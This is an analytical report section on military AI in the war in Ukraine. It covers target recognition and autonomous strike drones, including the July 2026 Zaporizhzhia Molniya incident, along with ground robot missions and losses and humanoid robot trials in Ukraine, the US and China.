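In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. Most of its examples are failures. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet lock onto an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw". He said that guidance worked reasonably well on fixed-wing drones, but that FPV drones had trouble following moving targets and their cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away. CSIS had reported three months earlier that recognition worked at an average of 1 km in combat. Differences in cameras, weather and target size could explain some of the gap, as could CSIS's partial reliance on companies' descriptions of their own products.

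The Institute for the Study of War was right about mid-2025, but its judgement is out of date for terminal guidance, which the Kyiv Independent describes as fairly standard on FPV drones by the time of its report. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, says that terminal guidance spread to short-range quadcopters in 2025 and to fixed-wing "middle strike" drones in 2026. From that spring, Ukraine used the fixed-wing drones to attack Russian supply convoys up to around 150 miles behind the front. Axe argues that terminal guidance largely solved the jamming problem that had disillusioned Jajcay. He is an enthusiast for these weapons, and he doesn't give a hit rate or the share of drones that have guidance. Ukraine doesn't publish the share either, so "everywhere" could mean a tenth of the drones or most of them.

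Soldiers' accounts suggest that the software now helps find targets as well as hit them. A soldier quoted in Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив* ("Found it, hit it") says that the AI can detect a target a kilometre away and put a square around it before the pilot notices anything. In October 2026, Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* reported that both armies were using drones that find, follow and destroy targets, and that Ukrainian soldiers said people still decided whether to attack. In September, *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку*, from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, said that the technology could not yet fully replace an operator.

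This arrangement leaves the pilot's legal role unchanged but may weaken it in practice. A pilot with a few seconds to approve a target that the software has marked on a poor picture may only be agreeing with the software, whereas one who found the target himself has his own reason for thinking it is a target.

Getting one person to control several drones has proved harder. In March 2025 CSIS found only small-scale experiments with swarms, meaning groups of drones that coordinate with one another. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that one Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones at once. Soldiers set the target, and the drones coordinated which would drop its bombs and when. This took a crew of three instead of nine. Ukraine has also tested a "mothership", a larger drone that carries smaller ones. The Ukrainian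 government said in May 2025 that one such system could find targets and strike them with two FPV drones up to 300 km away. The Institute for the Study of War said its effectiveness was unclear.

### Drones that choose their own targets

Many people date the first autonomous killing to Libya in 2020. In a March 2021 report, a UN panel of experts described how forces loyal to the government in Tripoli attacked the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive. The panel said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

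The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself or killed anyone. It described what the weapon was programmed to do but did not show which mode its operators used, and "remotely engaged" could just as well describe remote control. STM's chief executive said afterwards that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. Even so, the case shows how early an autonomous weapon may have reached a battlefield.

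A more specific Ukrainian claim comes from a seller, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the drone maker Aero Center. He described a single test in 2024 in which quadcopters flew to the front and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, attacking any target they detected in a set area. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026) reports that the test used ten drones. According to *Україна провела випробування* (InternetUA, 2026), piloted drones sent to inspect the area found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the testers concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. Nobody has published footage of the attack itself, and the soldiers may have died from another cause. A Ukrainian commander told reporters that his own pilots used only semi-autonomous systems.

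In May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist reported Russian drones that flew in groups of up to six and had coloured wings so they could recognise one another. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day. They reportedly detected, classified and selected targets without anyone authorising the strike. The Institute for the Study of War treated them as a system still being tested.

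The best-documented case so far took place in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts believe that the drone was autonomous:

- The Molniya drones they examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
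- The drone was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting.
- The wreckage contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer was unencrypted. It held images of the terrain, and code that showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), an operator sent the drone to a specific petrol station, where it was meant to find the propane tanks. It failed to get round a building and exploded nearby. Bondar called the incident the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

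The code is the strongest part of this evidence. A missing antenna shows only that nobody was steering the drone, which is also true of a basic Shahed. The camera and terrain images could be used only for navigation. Ukraine's Vector reconnaissance drones carry the same Nvidia computer. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, but only Ukrainian experts have described the code. The reporters saw the computers in two other, unexploded drones, and the New York Times article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed three people.

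Even if the Ukrainian account is correct, the weapon is close to the Pentagon directive's line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. If the petrol station was the target, a person chose it and the software chose only where to hit it. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank it came across, it was choosing its own targets, which makes it an autonomous weapon. The drone fits the ICRC's definition more easily, because a match with a stored profile triggered, or would have triggered, the strike.

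Other reports suggest that Russia was using such drones repeatedly. Three days before the strike, DSnews' *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния"* (2026) carried a statement by Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as "Flash", that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas in large numbers at Zaporizhzhia. sUAS News' *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (2026) says that Ukraine first shot some down in late June, though the article mostly promotes the interceptor drones that did it. In August, Ukrainian military intelligence found the same Nvidia computer in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. A November study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute, *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), states as fact that Russian weapons can lock onto targets automatically and keep going after losing contact, but it cites Ukrainian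 intelligence for weapons that search for and choose targets themselves.

Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July that Ukrainian forces were also testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea. By late August there were no reports of deaths from those tests. Meduza says machine vision had been used at scale only for the final approach to a target that a person had chosen.

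### What the software gets wrong

Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake guns. CSIS says that software can spot decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but in the same study it lists decoys among the main obstacles to target recognition. Both can be true if recognition works well on the decoys in the training data and badly on new ones. Developers have to keep retraining their models as the other side changes its methods.

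A model can also fail when it is used in a new place. Breaking Defense reports that Ukrainian developers often train models for one sector of the front and one type of drone, because footage from high-flying reconnaissance drones may not suit a low-flying FPV drone. Most of Ukraine's wartime footage comes from cheap analogue cameras, which limits what any model can learn from it. In a trial in western Ukraine, light rain blurred the camera of a small attack drone and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it found its way back and reached the practice target, a parked car.

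Targeting software is better at finding people than at telling them apart. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software can distinguish a tank from a human, "but not more than that". Distinguishing a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, remained unsolved. One targeting module in the CSIS study, from the Ukrainian company ZIR System, recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as infantry, tanks and artillery, because soldiers near the front often travel in ordinary cars. Including civilian vehicles does little harm while a person picks the target, but software that attacked anything in that category could attack a family driving out of a village.

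Even a much better classifier would make many mistakes where civilians outnumber soldiers. Suppose software correctly flags 95 percent of soldiers and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilians. In a village with 10 soldiers and 200 civilians, it would flag about 10 of each, so about half of the people it marked for attack would be civilians. It would make no such errors in a trench with no civilians. This is why an interceptor drone that attacks Shaheds is a much safer use of autonomy than a drone that hunts people, and why the Kyiv Independent sees no chance of Ukraine soon letting its long-range drones choose targets over Russian cities.

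Surrender is even harder for a drone to recognise, because it depends on what a person does. The law forbids attacking someone who has clearly surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones, which works because a pilot is watching. None of the modules in the CSIS study is claimed to recognise raised hands or a dropped rifle. A wounded soldier lying still may also look much like one taking cover.

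Human control has not prevented attacks on civilians either, as Russian drone crews around Kherson showed. The only documented case of an autonomous drone killing civilians is the Zaporizhzhia strike, which killed three. So far, people have done far more harm with piloted drones than autonomous software has done by mistake, although the software has been used far less.

### How little testing is public

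Most public tests cover navigation or radio links. ZIR System flew a drone for three miles without GPS and brought it back to its starting point. Shield AI, an American company, flew its V-BAT reconnaissance drone in Ukraine while seven powerful jammers operated at once. The Pentagon's Gauntlet competitions compare drones under common conditions, but the published results do not isolate the effect of guidance software.

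A team in Ukraine's Defence Ministry runs the closest thing to a controlled test of target recognition. It keeps a set of images that developers may not train on, including tanks in unusual colours, under nets or hidden in bushes, and uses them to measure how often a model raises a false alarm. CSIS describes the method but gives no results for any model. The only false-alarm rate in its study, 1.6 percent, is for a microphone network that detects incoming drones and missiles.

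A test of the hit rate could be small. If unguided drones hit 20 percent of the time and guided ones 75 percent, about 15 launches of each, against the same targets and under the same jamming, would probably be enough to show the difference. Ukraine may have run such trials, but none appears to be public. Showing that a drone rarely attacks the wrong person would take far more work. Testers would need about 300 realistic trials without a mistake to be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, and they would have to repeat the trials whenever the other side changed its decoys or the developers changed the model.

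## Wheeled and tracked robots at the front

Attack drones are the main reason Ukraine has so many ground robots. Russian FPV drones now cover the approaches to the front so thickly that trucks and armoured ambulances can hardly use those routes. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) describes how Ukraine turned to small uncrewed vehicles to keep forward positions supplied. Almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a company or battalion that operates these vehicles.

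### What the robots do

Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 7,511 ground robot missions in January 2026 and 31,769 in November. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) gives the figures for January to August, Farrell gives October's, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* gives November's and the year's total of 203,019. September's figure is the total minus the other months.

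| Month, 2026 | Missions | Change on previous month |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | |
| February | 7,960 | +6% |
| March | 9,072 | +14% |
| April | 11,028 | +22% |
| May | 14,059 | +27% |
| June | 16,664 | +19% |
| July | 19,940 | +20% |
| August | 25,143 | +26% |
| September | About 28,500 | +13% |
| October | 31,398 | +10% |
| November | 31,769 | +1% |

Growth had almost stopped by November, possibly because of mud. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's war logistics go robotic in battle zones*, a commander in the 3rd Assault Brigade said robots carried up to 80 percent of the brigade's supplies in summer, and that their share fell to about 50 percent as the weather worsened and machines ran short.

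Units log these missions in DELTA, and Brave1 checks them, as it does drone strikes. Only successful missions earn points, so the total measures how much work the robots finish but not how often they fail.

The monthly totals combine supply and evacuation, but figures from individual formations give a rough split. In about a year, the Third Army Corps ran more than 18,000 missions, carried about 4,500 tons of cargo and brought out more than 600 wounded, according to UNITED24 Media (2026). That is about 250 kg per mission, which matches the 200 to 300 kg loads given in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026). If each evacuation carried one person, about one mission in 30 was an evacuation. National Guard robots moved nearly 6,200 tonnes and evacuated 499 soldiers, according to h.ua's *Наземні роботи виконали понад 200 тисяч фронтових місій* (2026), a summary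 of Ukrainian news reports. At 250 kg a trip, about one trip in 50 was an evacuation. So 97 or 98 percent of the logged missions were probably supply runs.

The National Guard units also laid 143,000 "mine and engineering obstacles", which presumably counts single mines and barriers, since no force lays that many minefields. Robots also clear mines. Casualty records will list a soldier who steps on a robot-laid mine as a mine victim, so they understate the harm ground robots do.

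Attacks are the least common and least documented use of these robots. No monthly total is public, and most of what is known comes from operations that units chose to film and publish.

### The position captured in April 2026

On 13 April 2026, President Zelensky said that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry for the first time in the war. He said the defenders surrendered and Ukraine lost nobody. The official text of the speech, *Every New Ukrainian Development Shortens the Distance to Peace* (President of Ukraine, 2026), gives no place, date or unit for the capture.

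404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests that Zelensky may have meant an assault north of Kharkiv by the Khartiia brigade, which used about 50 aerial drones and an unknown number of ground robots. But the brigade reported no prisoners from that assault, only bodies that its soldiers found when they secured the position. The assault also seems to be the operation near Lyptsi that the Institute for the Study of War dated to December 2024, 16 months before the speech.

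NV's *Ukrainian brigade stages first-ever successful robot-only offensive* (2025) gives the 3rd Assault Brigade's July 2025 account of its assault in the Kharkiv region. According to the brigade, FPV drones and ground robots carrying explosives hit Russian fortifications, and the soldiers inside a wrecked dugout surrendered when another robot approached. Deccan Herald describes a video from that summer that appears to show the same assault. In it, a cardboard sign reading "We want to surrender" rises above a trench, and two Russian soldiers climb out and walk to the Ukrainian lines.

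Operators steered the vehicles by remote control, and the surrender probably worked because they could see and read the sign. The video is good evidence that the July 2025 event happened, but nothing public firmly ties it to Zelensky's claim. If they are the same event, it was nine months old when he announced it. Ivan Stupak, a Ukrainian military analyst, told The Moscow Times (*Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots*, 2026) that the position was probably small and secondary, but that the next one might be larger.

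### The five soldiers near Dobropillya

The action near Dobropillya, in which three aerial drones and two ground robots killed five Russians, is better documented. It matches an operation that Ukraine's 33rd Separate Assault Regiment publicised in mid-July 2026. According to Gwara Media (2026), the regiment's video shows two robots with machine guns attacking two houses where five Russian soldiers were hiding, while FPV drones supported them. Gwara Media doesn't name the place, so the match is based on the number of dead, the machines and the buildings.

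The commander of the regiment's drone battalion, identified only as Artem, described the attack in Kramarenko, in *The Ukrainian military has shown ground robots armed with machine guns*. Intelligence had located the Russians, and quadcopters watched the houses and directed the fire. The robots drove up and opened fire, and the aerial drones followed. One soldier ran to a neighbouring building, where a heavy drone hit him. Intercepted radio calls showed the Russians reporting machine-gun fire without realising robots were shooting at them. Artem said both robots came back undamaged.

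People controlled all of these machines from cover. According to razomua.media's *Instead of an assault group — a robot*, the ground robots were Droid TW 12.7s, tracked vehicles with both manual and AI-assisted aiming. It is unclear whether the crews used the AI assistance. Even if they did, they had chosen the houses and the men inside as targets, so the robots would be semi-autonomous at most under the Pentagon's directive.

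The regiment supplied the death toll and edited the video itself. The account also suggests that the machine guns mainly pinned the men down while the aerial drones did much of the killing, so it is unclear how many of the five the ground robots killed. Gun robots had already fought in the area in August 2025, when the 93rd Mechanised Brigade used them alongside a reconnaissance company and artillery to help retake two villages near Dobropillya, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's 93rd Brigade shows how it has mopped up and taken control* (2025).

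### Why most of them stay in support

In a RAND commentary after Zelensky's announcement, Jacob Parakilas called the capture a milestone but warned against reading too much into it. He argued that three problems keep wheeled and tracked robots mostly out of infantry combat, although they are simple and cheap.

Obstacles limit where wheeled and tracked robots can go, because few enemy strongpoints can be reached by paved road. The control link is also vulnerable. Jamming, weather or a hill can interrupt radio, while a fibre-optic cable limits how far the robot can go, and a blast or rough ground can cut it.

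A robot that drove itself could do without a link, but Parakilas considers this harder than driving a taxi through London, where there are at least road markings and traffic laws. Putting the computing power on the robot adds cost and complexity, and putting it anywhere else means the robot needs the link again. Ground robots that have some autonomy tend to use it for narrow tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions that have already been identified.

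All of this matters less for a supply run. A small, low vehicle is harder to spot than a truck and much cheaper to lose. It still needs an operator, so it saves little labour, but the operator survives when the robot is destroyed.

Events in the eight months since then have mostly supported Parakilas's view. The number of missions nearly tripled between April and November, almost all of it in support. Satellite links have made it easier for Ukraine to control its robots, while Noone reports that Starlink cut off Russian military use of its terminals in February 2026. Self-driving has improved less, and Noone reports that even robots with the latest vision systems struggle to cross the churned-up ground between the lines.

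Parakilas's argument favors legged robots only in that they could, in principle, climb obstacles that stop tracked ones. They would need the same control link and would have at least as much trouble navigating a battlefield on their own.

### Losses

Reliable loss rates for ground robots do not seem to be public, only scattered figures for how long one lasts. A Ukrainian soldier quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said his unit used a single Termit robot for 18 trips in a month, totalling 88.5 hours on the move. Soldiers are more likely to talk about a robot that lasted, so 18 trips is probably well above average.

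The only average lifespan comes from *Ground robots*, a personal web page that gives no source for it. It says a supply robot costs $15,000 to $20,000 and survives seven or eight missions. That lifespan is at least plausible. At that rate, the 203,000 missions from January to November would have used up about 27,000 robots. Ukraine signed contracts for more than 22,000 in roughly the first half of the year, yet Noone put the number in service in September at several thousand. Slow deliveries and heavy losses could together explain that gap.

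If the average is right, a $17,500 robot costs about $2,300 per mission, or $9 per kilogram delivered. A $100,000 humanoid that carried 20 kg per mission and lasted for the same number of missions would cost about $670 per kilogram.

Drones destroy many of the robots, so Ukrainian units often drive them at night, according to a second Lowy Institute article. Mud and faulty electronics stop others. In Euromaidan Press' *“Future of war” meets Ukraine’s black soil*, a Ukrainian commander says combat robots often don't survive their first battle. Ukraine claims to have hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but Vivdych (2026) points out in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that the General Staff's own tally since 2022 is only 3,213. The larger figure may include robots that were damaged and repaired, or hit more than once.

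The largest reported robot assault also seems to have ended badly. In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels described 28 armed Ukrainian robots advancing near Lyman, in the Donetsk region. According to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, the channels said two carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried anti-tank weapons and eight were built to blow themselves up. They also said Russian forces repelled the attack. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that Russian drones won, but argues that it hardly matters because Ukraine is building robots by the tens of thousands. That may be right for machines that cost $17,500 each, but the argument would be much harder to make if the 28 robots had been humanoids.

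Ukraine has also tried delivering ground robots by air and sea instead of driving them to the target. In September, heavy drones dropped attack robots more than 10 km behind Russian lines, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Makes World-First Airborne Robot Assault Behind Russian Lines During Counteroffensive*. An uncrewed boat carried the robot used in the July landing on the Kinburn Spit. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, notes that a raid on the same spit in August 2024 had required special forces from five units.

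Larger robots have these problems too. Russia's Uran-9, which resembled an infantry fighting vehicle, had a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles. In trials in Syria, its control link reached only 300 to 500 metres in built-up areas and dropped out for 1 to 90 minutes at a time, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026). Its running gear, weapons and sights also had problems. The Russians concluded that such robots would not be fit for combat for another 10 to 15 years.

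Those trials took place before FPV drones became widespread, and a vehicle of that size would be an easier target today. A humanoid is much smaller, but it is taller than most ground robots and no faster. The Droid's top speed is 7 km/h, while a humanoid at human walking pace moves at about 5 km/h. Its height would be less of a disadvantage in a trench or a building, if it could get there.

### Robot dogs

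Companies and armies in several countries have shown armed quadruped robots. The American firm Ghost Robotics showed one with a rifle in 2021, and the US Army tested a gun-carrying version in Saudi Arabia in 2024. In 2022 a Russian company displayed a robot dog with a rocket launcher, which observers quickly recognised as a Unitree model under a cover. The Chinese army showed a robot dog with an automatic rifle during a joint exercise with Cambodia in May 2024, and Chinese state television has since shown heavier "robot wolves" in drills.

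Exercises and exhibitions are weak evidence about combat. The robot dogs that Ukrainian soldiers tried out near the front in 2024 were unarmed scouts, and in September 2026 Tollast still described quadrupeds at the front as a prospect. Armed robot dogs may have fought without much publicity, but they are clearly not a routine weapon yet. Robot dogs can climb stairs and rubble that stop a tracked vehicle, but they carry only small loads. The one that walked 10 km in the Woven by Toyota tests carried 5 kg, about a fiftieth of what a Ukrainian supply robot delivers.

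### The threat and the rivalry

Ground robots kill far fewer people than drones do. In June 2026 Ukrainian drones made about 200,000 successful strikes, while ground robots completed fewer than 17,000 logged missions, nearly all of them deliveries. Even if every ground mission had been an attack, drones would have made about 12 times as many. Ground robots do help to kill indirectly, by delivering ammunition and laying mines.

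The main effect of these robots so far may be to keep soldiers alive. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, cites a Ukrainian General Staff claim that robots have cut personnel casualties by up to 30 percent. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, says that units using robots could need up to 30 percent fewer infantry. Kramarenko reports a plan to replace up to 30 percent of personnel in the most dangerous sectors by the end of 2026. It is a little suspicious that three different claims share the same figure.

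Much of the best evidence comes from Biletskyi's corps and its 3rd Assault Brigade, including the surrender in 2025, the 18,000 missions and probably the assault near Lyman. The corps is good at publicity, and other units may get less out of the same machines.

Even so, ground robots already do most of the jobs that people propose for military humanoids, such as carrying supplies and bringing back the wounded. One has also held a position. According to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, the Third Army Corps reportedly left a robot with a machine gun to guard part of the line alone for 45 days in late 2025. It needed reloading and maintenance every 48 hours, so the robot went back or somebody came forward about 22 times.

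A humanoid would have to do such jobs better than a $17,500 cart, or do something the cart can't, such as lifting an unconscious man onto a stretcher or carrying him up from a cellar. Evacuations made up only 2 or 3 percent of missions in the two formations for which there are figures, though the share might be higher if robots could reach more of the wounded.

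## Trials of humanoid robots for military use

In February 2026 Foundation, a San Francisco start-up, sent two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine. It was the first known trial of humanoid robots in a war. Nearly all public information about the trial comes from the company.

### Two Phantoms in Ukraine

The Phantom MK-1 robots mostly did logistics work in dangerous areas, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*, which summarises a CNBC report. A second summary of that report, Kravchenko's *CNBC*, says they delivered and retrieved cargo. The US government supported the trial and Ukrainian officials took part. Sankaet Pathak, Foundation's chief executive, said the robots had shown their potential for this kind of work.

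Wu Minwen (2026), in China Youth Daily, the newspaper of China's Communist Youth League, says instead that the robots did reconnaissance, and that they turned out to do much the same things as tracked robots, only in a human shape. According to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Receives Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots for Testing*, Mike LeBlanc, a former US Marine who co-founded Foundation, named both resupply and reconnaissance as uses when the robots went to Ukraine. This may be the source of the confusion over their task. None of these accounts mentions a robot firing a weapon there.

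The Phantom MK-1's limits are clearer than its trial results. It carries about 20 kg and lacks the battery life for large-scale use. It is not waterproof, so it is of little use outdoors in Ukraine in February. It has about 20 motors, all of which have to work. When journalists from Time visited the company, one of the robots fell over several times. Militarnyi puts the price at about $150,000, 50% more than the rough guess of $100,000 used in the cost comparisons above.

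Foundation does not seem to have published any data from the trial, and no Ukrainian unit appears to have published an assessment. A useful report would give the number of trips and falls, the distances covered and the hours between charges, and would say who steered the robots and how near they came to Russian forces. The company's admissions are more credible than its praise, because it has no reason to invent faults. Its claim of "potential" for logistics work is vague, and could describe fifty deliveries under shellfire or three in a safe area.

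Sources differ on the plans for the next model. In the spring, Foundation expected the Phantom MK-2 to appear in April with waterproofing, larger batteries and a load of up to 80 kg. CNBC later reported a load only twice the MK-1's, or about 40 kg. Wu, writing at the end of October, still puts the launch in "next April", so either the robot is a year late or Wu copied an old date. Wu also reports a target price of about $20,000 and a plan to build 50,000 MK-1s by the end of 2027, roughly as many humanoids as all the world's makers may ship in 2026. Foundation has $24 million in research contracts with the US Army, Navy and Air Force, which would buy 160 Phantoms at the present price.

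Foundation intends the Phantom to fight. Time's *Can AI replace human soldiers?* (2026) describes the robot holding a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica of an M-16 rifle, and quotes LeBlanc's aim that it should use "any kind of weapon that a human can". LeBlanc sees a moral imperative to send robots to war in place of soldiers. However, holding a replica rifle for a reporter does not show that the robot can aim a real one under fire. In June, English News in Levels' *Could Humanoid Robots Be Heading for the Battlefield?* (2026) described the Phantom's current work as rudimentary tasks such as moving children's blocks. Foundation says that a person would authorise any use of force, which is stricter than the Pentagon's directive requires.

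### The US Army's competition

The US Army ran a more open test, a prize competition called xTechHumanoid. Under the rules described in *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers* (Hepburn, 2025), companies sent in five-page papers between August and October 2025. Up to ten finalists would receive $25,000 each and demonstrate their machines to military experts a year later. The prizes were $75,000 for a complete humanoid and $30,000 for a component such as a sensor or a power system, with up to $1.25 million more for follow-on contracts.

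The total is $1.74 million, less than 0.2 percent of the $1 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on small attack drones over two years. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, described the competition as a way to survey the industry quickly and avoid studies that take years, according to TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026).

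According to Baptista, the Army was considering humanoid robots for reconnaissance, security, clearing obstacles, handling hazardous materials, and attack and defence in cities. *Army xTechHumanoid Competition Highlights Aptima’s Fully Autonomous Robot Mobility Research* (2026) adds bomb disposal and logistics.

The U.S. Army's humanoid robot competition drew 103 entries, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Selects Five Winners in Humanoid Robot Competition* (2026). Nine of the ten finalists showed their technology at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia, on 9 and 10 September 2026, and the Army named five winners.

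| Winner | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Alex, a complete humanoid |
| ACEs Group | Energy storage |
| Hydroplane | A compact, long-duration power source |
| RAS Labs | Touch sensors for robot fingertips |
| Velocity Explorations | Software that turns commanders' orders into robot actions |

Alex has 29 joints, motors built to survive impacts and some ballistic protection. It combines AI with control by a human operator. The Army hasn't published scores, a list of the tasks or the number of falls, so outsiders can't tell how well Alex performed or whether any task was harder than walking and picking things up.

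The rules had allowed prizes for two complete humanoids and three components, but the Army chose one humanoid and four components. That may mean no other humanoid was good enough, though the Army may have counted the entries differently. Two of the four components supply power, and after the event the Army named power and endurance as subjects for further research. Limited power and endurance had also held back the Phantoms in Ukraine. The fingertip sensors measure pressure, an object's shape and whether it is slipping, according to InternetUA, and a robot needs all of this information to turn a key or change a magazine reliably. Terrill (2026), in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, judged that the companies were still a long way from mass-producing Terminator-style robots.

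### What the Chinese documents contain

China makes nearly all the world's humanoids, so military humanoids would most likely appear in large numbers there first. Baptista's review for Reuters of more than 100 procurement notices, academic papers, patents, official publications and company documents found that Chinese military institutions are testing humanoids against battlefield requirements, trying to buy robots and the technology to train them, and studying how the machines might work alongside troops. Interest picked up in 2024, when the National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Military Sciences hosted a forum with a session on military humanoids. The work gained momentum in 2025 and 2026, but it concentrated on perception, handling objects and training data, so the robots are still learning basic skills.

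The most detailed scenario comes from an August 2025 paper by researchers at the university's test centre in Xi'an. They modelled an assault on an enemy-held building in which two assault teams shared six "combat robots" and cleared the building with ground troops, floor by floor and room by room. The robots could be humanoids, robot dogs or uncrewed vehicles, so in theory the plan would work without humanoids.

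The researchers assumed equipment that could be available within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. That whole range falls after the period this report covers, which ends in 2029. The paper did not specify what weapons the robots would carry, when they could fire or how they would deal with civilians, so it left out most of what would determine whether such an assault is lawful.

A July 2025 article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, went further, arguing that humanoids could move "from supporting combat toward primary combat". It also discussed letting a robot fire on a living target once a person had verified the target. By the Pentagon's standard, that robot would be a semi-autonomous weapon, at least if a person had also selected the target. Two days after the Beijing robot games ended in August 2026, the newspaper called on researchers to move new technology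 for robotic "combatants" from laboratories to training grounds faster.

These documents are good evidence of intent but weaker evidence of capability. A procurement notice shows that someone wanted a robot, and an academic paper may reflect one laboratory's hopes for funding. No known operational unit has an armed humanoid, but this isn't conclusive, because a secret programme would leave few public traces. However, a force that had fielded such machines in numbers would need contracts, training courses and maintenance, and a review of this size would probably have found some evidence of them.

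The state-owned arms company NORINCO has built the best-documented Chinese military humanoid. Global Times' *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026) describes the Fuxi, a full-size machine that the company showed in Beijing in August. Its planned uses include reconnaissance, patrols, sentry duty and jobs in hazardous areas. On sentry duty, it can identify people and raise an alarm. An operator can control its whole body remotely through a system for robots of around 90 kg that copies the operator's movements in real time. The company's description mentions no weapon.

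Sruti (2026) reported in *Robot Soldiers In The Making?* on 3 December 2026 that China had unveiled a military humanoid for reconnaissance, combat engineering and hazardous operations. Its jobs overlap with the Fuxi's, so it may be the same robot or a closely related model.

Footage of such a machine can prove that it exists and did the filmed action at least once, but not how many attempts the crew needed, how long the battery lasted or whether any unit owns one. An operator may be standing just out of shot, and the Fuxi is designed to have one. Some footage proves even less. In December 2025 the Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for operations around Taiwan, released an AI-generated montage of humanoids and robot dogs overwhelming the island's defences.

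### Ukraine's humanoid competition and the Army of Robots

Ukraine has more reason than any other country to put a humanoid into combat quickly, and it often fields unfinished machines and fixes them later. The Ukrainian military's competition, advertised with an image of Terminator-style robots, offered grants for humanoid designs. Its stated aim, quoted by Noone, was to "maximise the automation of the front lines" and reduce the risk to soldiers. In *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, Amir (July 2026) predicted that cost and technical limits would favour simpler wheeled machines for now. No winning humanoid appears to have reached the front.

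Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky dismissed as defence minister in July, announced a more ambitious project in late September. He called it the Army of Robots, after the Army of Drones he launched in 2022. He no longer runs a ministry, so he has to raise money and persuade the army to take the machines. He has started his own fund and company, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'*.

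Reports differ on what Fedorov aims to achieve by the end of March 2027, the six-month deadline he set himself. *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?* (Parakilas, 2026) quotes the goal as the first "confirmed battlefield result using a humanoid robot". The Jerusalem Post, citing Ukrainska Pravda, says the humanoid has to kill a Russian soldier. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots* that Fedorov wants to field "humanoid-like" robots by then and mount an assault with no infantry by the autumn of 2027.

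A robot that carried a battery to a trench would satisfy two of these versions but not the third. The term "humanoid-like" is even looser, since it might cover a torso with two arms on a tracked base, which this report would count as a ground robot. More than two months into the six-month period, no confirmed result appears to be public.

He could perhaps meet even the strictest version by filming one remote-controlled humanoid with a gun. That would make headlines, but it would be weak evidence about humanoids as weapons. The first capture of a position by a ground robot, in April, was similarly weak evidence, because the next eight months brought many more supply runs and few known captures.

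Some of the jobs Fedorov described for humanoids are modest, such as reloading a machine gun, replacing a battery or installing a sensor. Others are far more dangerous. According to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots*, the first machines are meant to be cheap, "humanoid-like" robots that carry ammunition, bring out the wounded, clear mines and hold positions. Fedorov wants tens of thousands of machines at $10,000 to $20,000 each.

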